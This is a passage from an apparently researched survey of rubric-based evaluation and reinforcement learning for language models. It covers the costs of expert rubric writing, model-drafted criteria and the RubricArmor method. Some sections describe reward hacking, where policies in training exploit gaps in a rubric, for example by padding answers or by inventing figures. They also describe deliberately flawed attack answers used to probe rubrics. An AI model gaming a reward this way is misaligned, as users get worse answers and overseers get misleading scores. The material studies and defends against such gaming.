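Even $112 per case leaves out some of the work that writing a rubric can require. The conversations came from recorded consultations, so nobody had to invent a prompt, and Shah and colleagues account for the cost of preparing the cases in a separate paper. Clinicians could also start from a rubric that the software had filled in from the case. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating the chart, which left about three for the clinician to think up. But the 919 hours also include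 tasks that a simpler project could skip, such as guessing whether each case was real or synthetic. A model can draft a rubric for about two cents, but that price doesn't include an acceptance test.

### Who writes the criteria and what they earn

The $100 an hour is a round number used to estimate costs, and other projects' rates are very different. *JudgmentBench* (2026) asked 51 lawyers to assess legal documents, some by scoring them against rubrics and others by comparing them in pairs. It valued the time of lawyers at two large US firms at $1,000 an hour and that of lawyers recruited through Snorkel AI at $125. The first rate looks more like a firm's billing rate than a lawyer's pay. In China, *LexPilot* (2026) used the data company Panshi Data to hire two reviewers with master's degrees in law for $15 an hour and undergraduates for $7. At these rates, the 17.7 minutes behind an accepted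 clinical rubric would cost $296 at a large US law firm, $37 through Snorkel AI, and $4.40 with the *LexPilot* reviewers.

Companies that recruit experts for AI developers have turned such work into an industry. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing pay some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors hundreds of dollars an hour. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. The contractors have no set hours, and some work ten hours a week while others work forty or more, on projects that last weeks or months.

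Many of the people who write rubrics are between jobs. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, writers without enough work, employees working a second job in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find a position. The Verge and New York Magazine investigated conditions at Mercor. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* excerpts their report in English, and 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) carries a longer version in Chinese. The report follows a former journalist, called Katya as a pseudonym, who had lost a content marketing job to automation and answered an advert for copywriting that paid from $45 an hour.

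After an interview with an AI system and a background check, Katya joined several hundred people on a Mercor rubric project. They made up questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took a few hours and then went to other workers for review. Katya liked the work and thought the pay was good, but the managers called the customer only "the client" and didn't say what the data was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Mercor sent her its next offer on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed.

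This is one worker's experience, so it doesn't show how often projects end this way, and most of the workers in the report asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. But Fortune also describes work that comes in separate projects without set hours, so some insecurity seems to be part of the arrangement.

Pay also varies between companies for similar work. On 4 December 2026, platforms' median advertised rates for jobs in law, medicine and finance open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI, according to *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily tally of adverts by the job board AITraining.jobs. Advertised rates can differ from what people earn, and may not account for unpaid time spent on applications or waiting for work. Wang and colleagues say that hourly pay on ProfBench often exceeded that of full-time jobs in the same professions.

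These conditions may affect the rubrics as well as their authors. A writer who doesn't know whether a rubric will be used for evaluation or training can't judge how much effort to put into closing loopholes. If a project ends within days, the people who understood why a criterion was included may be unavailable when that criterion needs changing.

### Rubrics for 32,000 prompts

A hundred prompts can be enough for a benchmark, but training often uses far more. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 40,000 medical and science prompts, using rubrics that a model drafted. The next table estimates the time and cost of writing rubrics by hand for a smaller set of 32,000 prompts, at the rates of the published projects and at $100 an hour.

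| Rate taken from | Hours per prompt | Total hours | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical project, per accepted rubric | 0.30 | 9,500 | $0.95 million |
| Clinical project, per rubric used | 0.56 | 18,000 | $1.8 million |
| PPT-EVAL (correcting drafts) | 1.25 | 40,000 | $4 million |
| ProfBench | 10–20 | 320,000–640,000 | $32–64 million |
| ResearchRubrics | 28 | roughly 900,000 | about $90 million |

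If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, the lowest estimate is about five years of work for one person and the highest about 500. The lowest and highest rates differ by a factor of 94, which splits into two parts:

$$\frac{27.7\ \text{hours}}{17.7\ \text{minutes}} \approx \underbrace{\frac{25.7}{5}}_{\text{criteria per prompt}} \times \underbrace{\frac{65\ \text{min}}{3.5\ \text{min}}}_{\text{time per criterion}} \approx 5 \times 18$$

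The ResearchRubrics rubrics are about five times as long as the clinicians' rubrics, and each criterion took about 18 times as much time. Several differences between the projects help explain the extra time per criterion. ResearchRubrics needed new prompts, whereas the clinicians received finished cases. Two more people reviewed each ResearchRubrics prompt, while an automatic test determined whether a clinical rubric was accepted. The clinicians also had much less to learn, because their typical transcript was 419 words and their rubrics only had to check whether a note recorded the conversation faithfully. By contrast, writing criteria for a report on, say, the causes of a war requires knowing what a good historian would include. The ResearchRubrics total may also include time spent grading.

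The published figures don't show how much each of these differences contributes, but they do suggest that the type of task affects a budget more than an expert's hourly rate does. The clinical rate is a reasonable starting point for short answers based on material the author already has, but it would be far too low for research reports.

Commercial projects may fall in between. Each task on Katya's project took a "few hours." If that means four, writing 32,000 prompts with ideal answers and criteria would take 128,000 hours, and at $45 an hour the writers would earn about $5.8 million. The customer would pay more, because the vendor also has to cover recruitment, review and profit.

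The leading AI companies can afford any of the sums in the table. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have together paid billions of dollars for professionals to define good work in their fields. For a university group, even $1 million would be a very large grant to spend on rubrics. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, enough to supply even 900,000 hours at 30 hours each. But most of them aren't doctors, so a project on one medical specialty could draw on only a small fraction of them.

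Writing rubrics by hand is more feasible for smaller training sets. The run in *Autorubric* used about 320 prompts with expert-curated criteria. Rubrics for that many prompts would take about 95 hours at the clinical rate, which a small group could manage in a few weeks, and about 8,900 hours at the ResearchRubrics rate.

These totals assume that the cost per rubric stays the same as a project grows. It might fall as authors gain experience, as half of the clinicians reported. It might also rise, because a larger project has to recruit and train people beyond the most willing and able. At the clinical project's pace, the same 20 people would need more than four years to produce 32,000 accepted rubrics.

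### Paying for each answer graded

Human grading soon costs more than writing the rubric, because a team pays for the rubric once but pays for grading every time it scores an answer. The 3,069 assessments in *JudgmentBench*, enough for only one study, were worth an estimated $48,500, or about $16 each. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 12 hours to grade one PaperBench submission, which would cost $1,200 at $100 an hour. Elsewhere in the paper they say that grading takes "tens of hours", so $1,200 may be too low.

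Model judges cost much less, though the price depends heavily on the model. Starace and colleagues compared several with human verdicts, using macro F1:

| Judge | Cost per submission | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | $0 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 |

They chose o3-mini because o1 cost over twelve times as much and was barely more accurate. These are early 2025 prices, and newer models have since replaced both. In ProfBench, Wang and colleagues found an even wider price gap between judges of similar quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $41.46 for a full run of their judge test, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B cost 50 cents and scored 1.5 percentage points lower.

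Longer material also costs more to grade. For each PaperBench check, the judge rereads the research paper and the relevant files from the submission, for a total of about 50 million tokens (word fragments) of input per submission. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, spent $629 grading 2,304 reports with Gemini 2.5 Pro, an average of 27 cents each. To check its judges, it had ten PhD-level annotators label 12 reports, which required 3,695 decisions about whether a report met a criterion. Two people made each decision independently, and a third settled disagreements. At one minute per label, the two independent sets of labels would take 123 hours, or $12,300 at $100 an hour. Gemini could grade the same 12 reports for about $3.

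In evaluation, cheap grading makes an expensive rubric easier to justify. If a PaperBench rubric takes 50 hours at $100 an hour, it costs $5,000 to write. Starace and colleagues ran each model three times on each paper, so grading one model on one paper costs about $200. Grading would cost as much as writing the rubric only after 25 models. The clinical project shows the same effect. Seven software versions each wrote ten notes for each of 823 cases, or 57,610 notes. The clinicians' 919 hours come to less than a minute per note, and every new version lowers that figure.

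Training requires far more grading. One pass through 32,000 prompts, with eight rollouts each, produces 256,000 answers. At ten minutes per answer, a person would take about 43,000 hours to grade them, more than four times as long as writing all the rubrics at the clinical rate. A model judge would cost about $70,000 per pass at 27 cents per answer, or $17 million at $66 per answer. Human judges are impractical in training, and for long and complex answers even a model judge can cost more than the rubrics.

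### Paying again for revision

Rubrics also need changes after their first use. An author may discover an ambiguous criterion, or the model may improve so much that many answers meet all the criteria. The second happened in the clinical project, where at least a quarter of the scores for the last three versions of Hyperscribe were 100%.

Published totals rarely show how long revision takes, because projects usually count it as writing time. Wang and colleagues' reviewers sent many criteria back for revision, but the paper doesn't list that time separately. Gandhi and colleagues fixed more faults after testing a sample of their rubrics on purpose-made slides, also without reporting the hours. Gandhi and colleagues' figure of 75 minutes per task for correcting model drafts is probably the closest available estimate. It may be too high for a small change to a working rubric, and too low if the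 reviser has to learn the subject first.

At that rate, revising all 32,000 rubrics once would take 40,000 hours. Revising only a tenth of them would take 4,000 hours and cost $400,000 at $100 an hour. A revision can also make old scores out of date. If one check in a PaperBench rubric changes, that check has to be graded again in every stored submission, which costs about 16 cents per submission with o3-mini. If the whole rubric changes, regrading would cost the full $66 per submission.

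During training, the delay may matter more than the money. Clinicians took five months to write the Hyperscribe rubrics, and each PaperBench rubric took weeks, but a model in training can change noticeably from one day to the next. To revise a tenth of the 32,000 rubrics within a week, a developer would need 100 people working full time. Training would have to pause in the meantime or continue with the old criteria.

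## Letting models draft the criteria

Few developers can pay people to write tens of thousands of rubrics, so many have a language model draft the criteria before training starts. The simplest way is to show the model a prompt and ask what a good answer should contain. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *RubricHub* that criteria drafted this way tend to be generic or have little to do with real answers. Most methods therefore give the drafting model more information than the prompt alone.

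### What the model works from

Gunjal and colleagues gave o3-mini or GPT-4o each prompt with its reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. The rubrics averaged about 7.5 criteria, so most must have stayed near the minimum. One medical prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer puts the total deficit at 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose) but recommends starting with about 150 mEq for safety. The rubric gives 5 points for recommending about 150 mEq. Any judge can check that, but the criterion is only as good as the reference answer. A common rule is to replace half the deficit first, here 390 mEq, and an answer that followed this rule would lose the points.

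Documents can supply the facts when nobody has written a reference answer. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a model search for relevant facts, constraints and common mistakes over several rounds, each building on the last, and then turn its notes into yes-or-no criteria. One example penalizes the claim that standard attention, the step in which a language model relates the words of a text to one another, takes O(n log n) computation. The computation actually grows with the square of the text's length, and a model drafting from the prompt alone might not include a check for that error. With GPT-5 doing the research and drafting, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 1,000 prompts scored 73.7 on ResearchQA, a test of research questions. That was 3.8 points above the best similar-sized model in the comparison, though the models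 also differed in their earlier training. *RubricRAG* (2026) instead searches other prompts that already have human-written rubrics.

A third approach is to show the model a better and a worse answer and ask what separates them. Li and colleagues cite projects that derive criteria from people's choices between pairs of answers. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ChasingTail, a method that compares several good answers to find criteria that separate the good from the very good. A criterion found this way distinguishes at least one real pair of answers, but it may reflect an incidental difference. If the better answer happens to be longer, for example, the model may write a criterion that rewards detail.

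RubricHub combines several of these ideas in a coarse-to-fine process. First, several models draft criteria from the prompt, a reference answer and a list of rules for good rubrics. A model then merges the drafts into a single rubric. Finally, a model compares two high-scoring answers and adds harder criteria that distinguish exceptional answers from excellent ones. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become "Does the code handle unusual inputs quickly?" Li and colleagues produced about 110,000 rubrics this way, with more than 30 criteria on average for medical and writing prompts.

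They also measured what each step added by training Qwen3-14B-Base, a model without instruction tuning, on rubrics from successive versions of the process. Its HealthBench score was 22.8 before training and 60.9 after training on rubrics that GPT-5.1 had drafted in one go. Adding the reference answer and rules raised the score to 63.8, merging several models' drafts raised it to 65.0, and the harder criteria raised it to 66.2. Plain drafting accounted for most of the gain, although much of that probably came from the base model learning to answer questions at all.

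In another test, Li and colleagues rewrote the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts, and the trained model's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. The new rubrics came from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro instead of GPT-4o, so better drafting models may explain part of the improvement.

Models seem to be worse at drafting penalties. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria about errors from their synthetic rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that useful penalties require anticipating the trained model's likely mistakes, which often takes human experience. Li and colleagues got a higher HealthBench score without penalties (66.2) than with them (63.2), but they attribute the difference to the judge, which was often wrong about negative criteria.

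### Two cents against $29.50

The clearest price comparison comes from the clinical study of Hyperscribe, a note-writing product. Shah and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the same transcripts and patient records that the clinicians had seen and asked it for one rubric of four to six criteria per case. All 823 of o3's rubrics cost about $14, or $0.02 each, while each accepted rubric written by a clinician cost about $29.50.

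Shah and colleagues compared how the model-written rubrics and the clinicians' rubrics ranked the notes, again using Kendall's tau. For the last three versions of Hyperscribe, the median tau was 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician's rubric and the model's, and 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics. The model's rankings therefore matched the clinicians' at least as closely as the clinicians' matched each other. For the first four versions, agreement was clearly lower between a clinician's rubric and the model's (0.34 to 0.44) than between two clinicians' rubrics (0.47 to 0.57).

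The change came when Hyperscribe's notes improved and the median score rose from about 84% to about 95%. When scores are this close together, one borderline criterion can reverse the order of two notes, so even careful clinicians' rubrics agree less. That lowers the level of agreement the model has to match. Averaged over the versions, agreement between clinicians fell by about 0.12 and agreement between clinicians and the model rose by about 0.06, so about two thirds of the model's catching up came from the clinicians' rubrics agreeing less.

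Shah and colleagues argue that compressed scores can't explain the other third, and they attribute it to better model-written rubrics. But o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so only the notes changed between versions. Perhaps the later notes differed mainly in ways that every rubric covered. The two compulsory criteria, on completeness and on not repeating the chart, made up a third to a half of each model-written rubric.

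The model's rubrics also didn't have to pass the acceptance test, which nearly half of the clinicians' rubrics had failed. In one respect this makes the model's result more impressive, since its first drafts were compared with rubrics that had already passed. But tau compares one rubric with another, so it doesn't show whether the model's rubric would score a clinician's preferred note above the one that clinician judged worst. Shah and colleagues already had those choices for every case, so they could have run the test without more clinical work.

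The task also suited a model because the transcript contained most of the information needed to draft the rubric. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, would benefit if cheap rubrics proved good enough to evaluate its product.

### Training on human and synthetic rubrics

A more direct test is to train one policy on each kind of rubric. Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on rubrics written by people and, separately, on rubrics that o3-mini wrote for the same prompts. They used 1,500 general prompts and 1,864 science and maths prompts.

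| Measure | Synthetic rubrics | Human-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score, general prompts | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Win rate, general prompts | 52.8 | 62.2 |
| Rubric score, expert prompts | 37.1 | 39.2 |
| Win rate, expert prompts | 46.4 | 51.8 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.0 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond accuracy | 36.6 | 36.2 |
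| GSM8K (school maths) accuracy | 79.2 | 79.9 |

Human-written rubrics did better on seven of the nine measures, but some of those results are weak evidence. The rubric scores come from held-out rubrics that people wrote under the same guidelines, so the policy trained on human criteria had been trained on similar ones. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the 6.9-point lead disappears after adjusting for length, so the human-written rubrics may simply have encouraged longer answers. The win rates on the project's own prompts are better evidence because Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the answers directly, but they could also reflect length.

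Scale AI, where the research took place, sells human-written data and benefits from a result like this one. But an earlier experiment at the same company had a different result. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 34.8% when trained with physicians' rubrics and 35.9% when trained with rubrics that o3-mini had drafted from reference answers. The synthetic rubrics did slightly better even though physicians also wrote the test criteria.

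The reference answers probably made the difference. When o3-mini drafted rubrics without them, the policy scored 32.0%, 2.8 points below its score with physicians' rubrics. That gap is close to the differences of 2.1 and 2.2 points in Rezaei and colleagues' rubric scores. A stronger drafter can make up for some of the missing information. In a similar run without references, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%. But if an expert has to write the reference answer, the human work moves from the criteria to the answer.

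### What the drafts leave out

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared model-written rubrics with human-written ones in *RubricBench*. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences, choosing pairs likely to mislead a judge, such as those in which the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long as the better one. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the lists. Seven models then tried to pick the better answer in each pair. They were right 47% to 60% of the time with their own rubrics and 73% to 85% of the time with the human rubrics. Each model improved by 22 to 28 percentage points.

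The five drafting methods Zhang and colleagues examined recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the drafted criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics. They call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, because a short human list can omit a sensible criterion.

Drafting more criteria didn't help much. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and repeated refinement made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate with only two human-written criteria per prompt (75.4%) than with a full rubric it wrote itself (58.0%).

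Some of the missing criteria concern whether the user's request makes sense. One user asked for Java code that would convert every possible SQL database query into one for MongoDB, another database system. The human rubric requires the answer to state that covering all cases is unrealistic. The model's rubric requires particular software libraries, and a judge using it preferred the answer that falsely claimed to cover everything. Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewards correct arithmetic with an invented rate.

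The gap was even larger on safety prompts. Gemini 3 Flash picked the better answer 25% of the time with its own rubrics and 91% with human ones, which included criteria for when to refuse.

These pairs were deliberately hard. On many ordinary prompts, even an incomplete list of criteria favours the better answer, so the gap would probably be smaller. That may be why the training experiments found differences of only a few points. A policy trained on such lists could still learn bad habits from prompts where the missing criterion determines which answer is better.

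### Experts who correct drafts

Some projects have experts revise a rubric drafted by a model instead of writing one from scratch. In *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks from ByteDance's Seed team, an expert writes the prompt and a reference answer. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts a rubric from them, and an expert develops it into the final version, usually with 15 to 40 criteria. A second expert in the same field reviews every criterion, and senior experts recheck about 30% of the tasks.

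*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Microsoft Research Asia, created office tasks by simulating whole organizations. A language model drafted the rubrics, and a separate model-based review checked them for errors, gaps and overlaps. During construction, 71 experts gave feedback on the tasks and rubrics. In the records, which cover 32,274 criteria for 1,051 candidate tasks, the experts recommended 3,842 edits, removals, merges or splits, or about 12 per 100 criteria. The team later adapted and selected criteria without another round of human review, so the experts did not approve the final wording of every one of the 4,836 criteria in the released benchmark.

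Twelve per hundred is low compared with ProfBench, where reviewers marked 41.4% of human-written criteria as needing improvement at some stage. The projects counted different things, but the drafts may also have had fewer faults, especially after the model-based review. Or the experts may have anchored on the drafts, keeping more of a plausible draft than they would have written themselves. Neither OfficeTown nor Xpertbench had other experts write rubrics from scratch for the same tasks, so nobody knows how strong any anchoring was.

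Anchoring is likely to matter most when a draft leaves out criteria. An expert who reads 30 reasonable criteria can easily correct a wrong figure in one of them but may not notice that a thirty-first is needed. If drafts for hard prompts omit half of what people consider essential, as in RubricBench, polishing the wording won't supply what is missing. As a quick precaution, the expert can list the essential points before opening the draft.

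### When one model writes both the answer and the criteria

A project that relies on models throughout can also become circular. A model might write the reference answer, derive the criteria from it and then judge the policy's answers. If the reference contains a mistake, the mistake becomes a criterion, and a judge prone to the same mistake awards points for repeating it. The policy's score rises, and nothing in the process exposes the error.

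Even when a reference answer is correct, the model drafting the criteria may have to fill in a lot. One science question in Gunjal and colleagues' data is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. Immulcifiers don't exist; the word is probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The reference answer is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. From that sentence, o3-mini produced seven criteria, including one worth 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers could change solubility. An answer can earn those points by describing a substance that doesn't exist, but misses them if it only points out the error.

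RubricHub has a milder form of the problem. Its last step compares two answers that scored highly on the draft rubrics, so an answer with strengths that the drafts don't cover is less likely to be one of the two. The new criteria can make the rubric stricter, but they tend to stay within the kinds of quality the drafts already cover.

Mei and colleagues went further and let the policy write its own rubrics. After one round of training on them, it did better on reasoning tests than a policy trained on GPT-5's rubrics, but it got worse at research tasks. Two more rounds recovered much of the loss. The reasoning tests have fixed answers, so those gains reflect more than the policy's agreement with its own rubrics. Searching for evidence also brings in facts from outside the model. Still, a policy can't write a criterion about an issue that neither its training nor its searches have covered.

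### Attacking a draft before training

Yang and colleagues' method, RubricArmor, tests a draft rubric for gaps by trying to exploit them. A model drafts a rubric from the prompt, then writes an answer meant to meet every criterion while seriously failing the task. If a judge gives this answer full marks, the drafting model checks whether the supposed flaw is real and serious, without seeing the rubric or the score. If it is, the model revises the rubric to catch it.

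For a prompt $x$ and a rubric $R$, let $s(x, y; R)$ be the share of criteria that answer $y$ meets. Let $q$ be 1 if the flaw is confirmed. An attack succeeds when

$$s(x, y; R) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad q = 1.$$

The revised rubric $R'$ replaces the old one only if

$$s(x, y; R') < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad b = 1,$$

where $b$ is 1 if a final review finds that the new criteria catch the flaw without damaging the valid ones. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

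An attack on the revised rubric for the dizzy patient could find an answer that meets all of the positive criteria, avoids the penalty on changing the dose, and adds that the patient should take potassium supplements. Lisinopril can raise potassium levels, so this advice could be dangerous. No criterion covers it, so a repair would add one.

Yang and colleagues first tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 70.1% for plain drafts and 74.0% for ChasingTail, the best of the other methods. Removing either part of the attack lowered accuracy, to 71.7% when the model only described possible flaws without writing an answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote an answer without a deliberate flaw. The improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them, since the number per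 rubric barely changed, rising on one benchmark from 4.4 to 4.7.

The choice of drafting model could matter more than the repairs. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, RubricArmor raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rubrics from 62.1% to 73.6%. Unrepaired rubrics from the stronger GLM-5.1 reached 85.4%, and repairs raised that only to 86.3%. A strong model can often solve the problem itself and write the solution into the criteria.

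The repaired rubrics also helped in training. Yang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 real user prompts and evaluated each on five measures. RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons. With RubricArmor, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 18.2% with plain drafts and 22.8% with ChasingTail. The margins were smaller for Qwen3-4B, with RubricArmor less than a point ahead of the next-best method on four of the five measures. All three models got their best average scores on a hard subset of HealthBench after training with RubricArmor. Physicians wrote the criteria for that test, so the models weren't scored against the drafting model's own criteria. The competing methods were all automatic, so the study doesn't show how the repaired rubrics would compare with human-written ones.

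RubricArmor is also partly circular. The same model drafts the rubric, attacks it, confirms the flaws, repairs them and reviews the repairs. Only the judge that grades the answers is a different model. If the drafting model wrongly treats potassium supplements as safe with lisinopril, it will miss that error in every round. Its attacks are also limited to the exploits it can generate, while a policy in training can find others by chance and learn to repeat those that earn a reward.

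## Why any fixed list of criteria leaves something out

RubricArmor can close only the gaps that a model finds before training starts. The argument that no fixed rubric can close them all has four premises:

1. Authors write criteria with certain answers in mind.
2. An author can list what a good answer should contain, but not every way in which an answer could go wrong.
3. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those with faults that no criterion covers.
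4. Qualities compete for the same space and effort, so a policy that pursues the listed ones neglects the rest.

If all four premises hold, a rubric that ranked a model's answers accurately before training may rank them badly afterward, even though its wording is the same. Each premise holds better for some tasks and training runs than for others.

### Writing for familiar answers

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of nine industry practitioners who built automatic checks for a language model's output. In the standard task, the model was given 100 tweets and had to find up to three well-known people or things in each tweet and describe each one in a sentence. The participants chose their criteria, usually starting from GPT-4's suggestions, and graded outputs as good or bad.

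Grading outputs changed the participants' criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't expected. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but later wanted to require this of only most names. A sixth participant noticed that the model sometimes kept a hashtag such as #Nike and sometimes wrote just "Nike", and wasn't sure whether this inconsistency was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Even participants who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria later revised their criteria.

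Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria may never settle, because people adapt them to whatever the model produces. Their study was too short to test this, since participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool. All nine participants had also answered a call for people interested in this problem. The study combines two kinds of change. Adding a criterion for an unforeseen fault fills a gap, and only this kind supports the premise that any fixed list leaves something out. Relaxing "all" to "most" after seeing the model fail may just lower the standard.

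An author can look at real answers before writing a rubric, but the rubric then reflects the faults in those answers. *DRACO* (2026), a project on training agents for long tasks, built a fixed rubric to compare with its own changing ones. The researchers sampled eight rollouts from the untrained policy for each of 90 tasks, had GPT-5.4 propose criteria, and reduced these to 21. A fault that occurs independently in one rollout in 1,000 has a 49% chance of being absent from all 720. The researchers also removed criteria that rarely applied or rarely separated one rollout from another, which is a sensible way to shorten a list but tends to remove criteria against faults that are still rare.

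### Listing merits and listing mistakes

A presence criterion rewards an answer for containing something, and an absence criterion rewards it for avoiding an error or an unwanted feature. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that rubric writers can list the facts, names, disclaimers and formatting an answer should contain, but can hardly list every way it could mislead, ramble or overstate its case. In the rubrics they studied, presence criteria carry most of the weight.

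Experts can anticipate some mistakes. In one of Rezaei and colleagues' rubrics, for a question about making a particular ring-shaped molecule from the chemical glyoxal, six of the 20 criteria are penalties. An answer loses 5 points for claiming that glyoxal undergoes a reaction called aldol condensation and 10 for proposing a geometrically impossible molecule. But these are the mistakes a chemist would expect on this question. The rubric also gives 2 points for discussing the yield of each step, but no criterion requires the yields to be right, so an answer could earn those points with invented figures.

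A finite list of criteria leaves things out when the criteria are specific and there is no limit to the ways an answer can be good or bad. In creative work, for example, *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) points out that a piece of writing can be good in ways its evaluator never anticipated. The paper calls this flaw "construct underrepresentation", the measurement theorist Samuel Messick's term for a test that covers too little of what it is meant to measure. It concludes that any rubric with a finite number of dimensions must have the flaw in principle. That conclusion is too broad, because the single criterion "the final answer is correct" covers every possible answer to an arithmetic problem.

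### How a rare fault becomes common

Suppose a fault deserves 5 points off, but no criterion covers it. If a share $p$ of answers has the fault, the average score is $5p$ points too high. That error is 0.05 points when 1% of answers have the fault, which is too small for anyone to notice, but it grows to 3 points under the same rubric when 60% do.

Whether the rate rises depends on how the fault affects the score. Many training runs maximize the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, the paper behind the ChasingTail method, use a known formula for the policy that does this best:

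$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r$ is the score. If answers with the fault score $\Delta$ higher than answers without it, the formula multiplies the odds of the fault by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

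Going from 1% to 60% raises the odds from 1:99 to 3:2, a factor of 148.5. The natural logarithm of 148.5 is 5.0, so a score advantage of $5\beta$ is enough.

| Rate of the fault | Score advantage needed, starting from 1% | Average points the rubric fails to deduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 0.05 |
| 5% | 1.7β | 0.25 |
| 20% | 3.2β | 1 |
| 60% | 5.0β | 3 |

In Zhang and colleagues' runs, $\beta$ was 0.01 and scores ranged from 0 to 1, so the advantage needed would be 0.05, about as much as one minor criterion adds to the score. This figure isn't a forecast, because the formula describes fully optimized policies while real runs stop earlier, and because GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the effective size of the penalty.

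The formula also shows that omitting a fault from the rubric is harmless if the fault doesn't affect the score, because its rate stays the same, or if it lowers the score, because it becomes rarer. The dangerous faults are those that help an answer meet other criteria. Suppose that padding an answer brings in facts that rightly earn 2 points, but makes it tiresome enough that it should lose 5, a net loss of 3. As the share of padded answers rises from 1% to 60%, the average score rises by 1.18 points while true quality falls by 1.77.

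Training runs often show this pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in two domains. The training score kept rising, while a separate measure of quality, taken outside the training domain, peaked and then fell. The result doesn't show whether the fall came from gaps in the rubric, errors by the judge, or both. Even the training score can stop rising. In *Autorubric*'s small run, the average rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over the first three passes through the data, then declined over the next two.

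The arithmetic assumes that the starting model already makes the mistake occasionally, and evidence on judge errors fits this assumption. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 judge errors into six kinds and found that the proportions barely changed during training, although the errors became more frequent in runs with a weak judge. The policies mostly did more of what they had done before. But categories this broad could include many new tricks, and the analysis didn't cover faults that no criterion mentions.

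### What missing criteria do to an update

Rezaei and colleagues derive a limit on how far missing criteria can push a training update off course. They assume that an answer's true reward $U$ is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, only some of which are in the rubric. The rubric's reward $R$ leaves out the others, so the difference between the two rewards is

$$Y = U - R = \sum_{k\ \text{missing}} w_k f_k$$

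where $f_k$ is 1 if missing criterion $k$ holds for the answer and 0 if not.

A basic policy-gradient method changes the model's parameters in the direction $g_R = \mathbb{E}[S \cdot R]$, where $S = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)$ is the direction that makes answer $o$ more probable. With the true reward, the direction would be $g_U = \mathbb{E}[S \cdot U]$, so the error is $\mathbb{E}[S \cdot Y]$. Because $S$ averages to zero, subtracting the mean of $Y$ leaves the error unchanged. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

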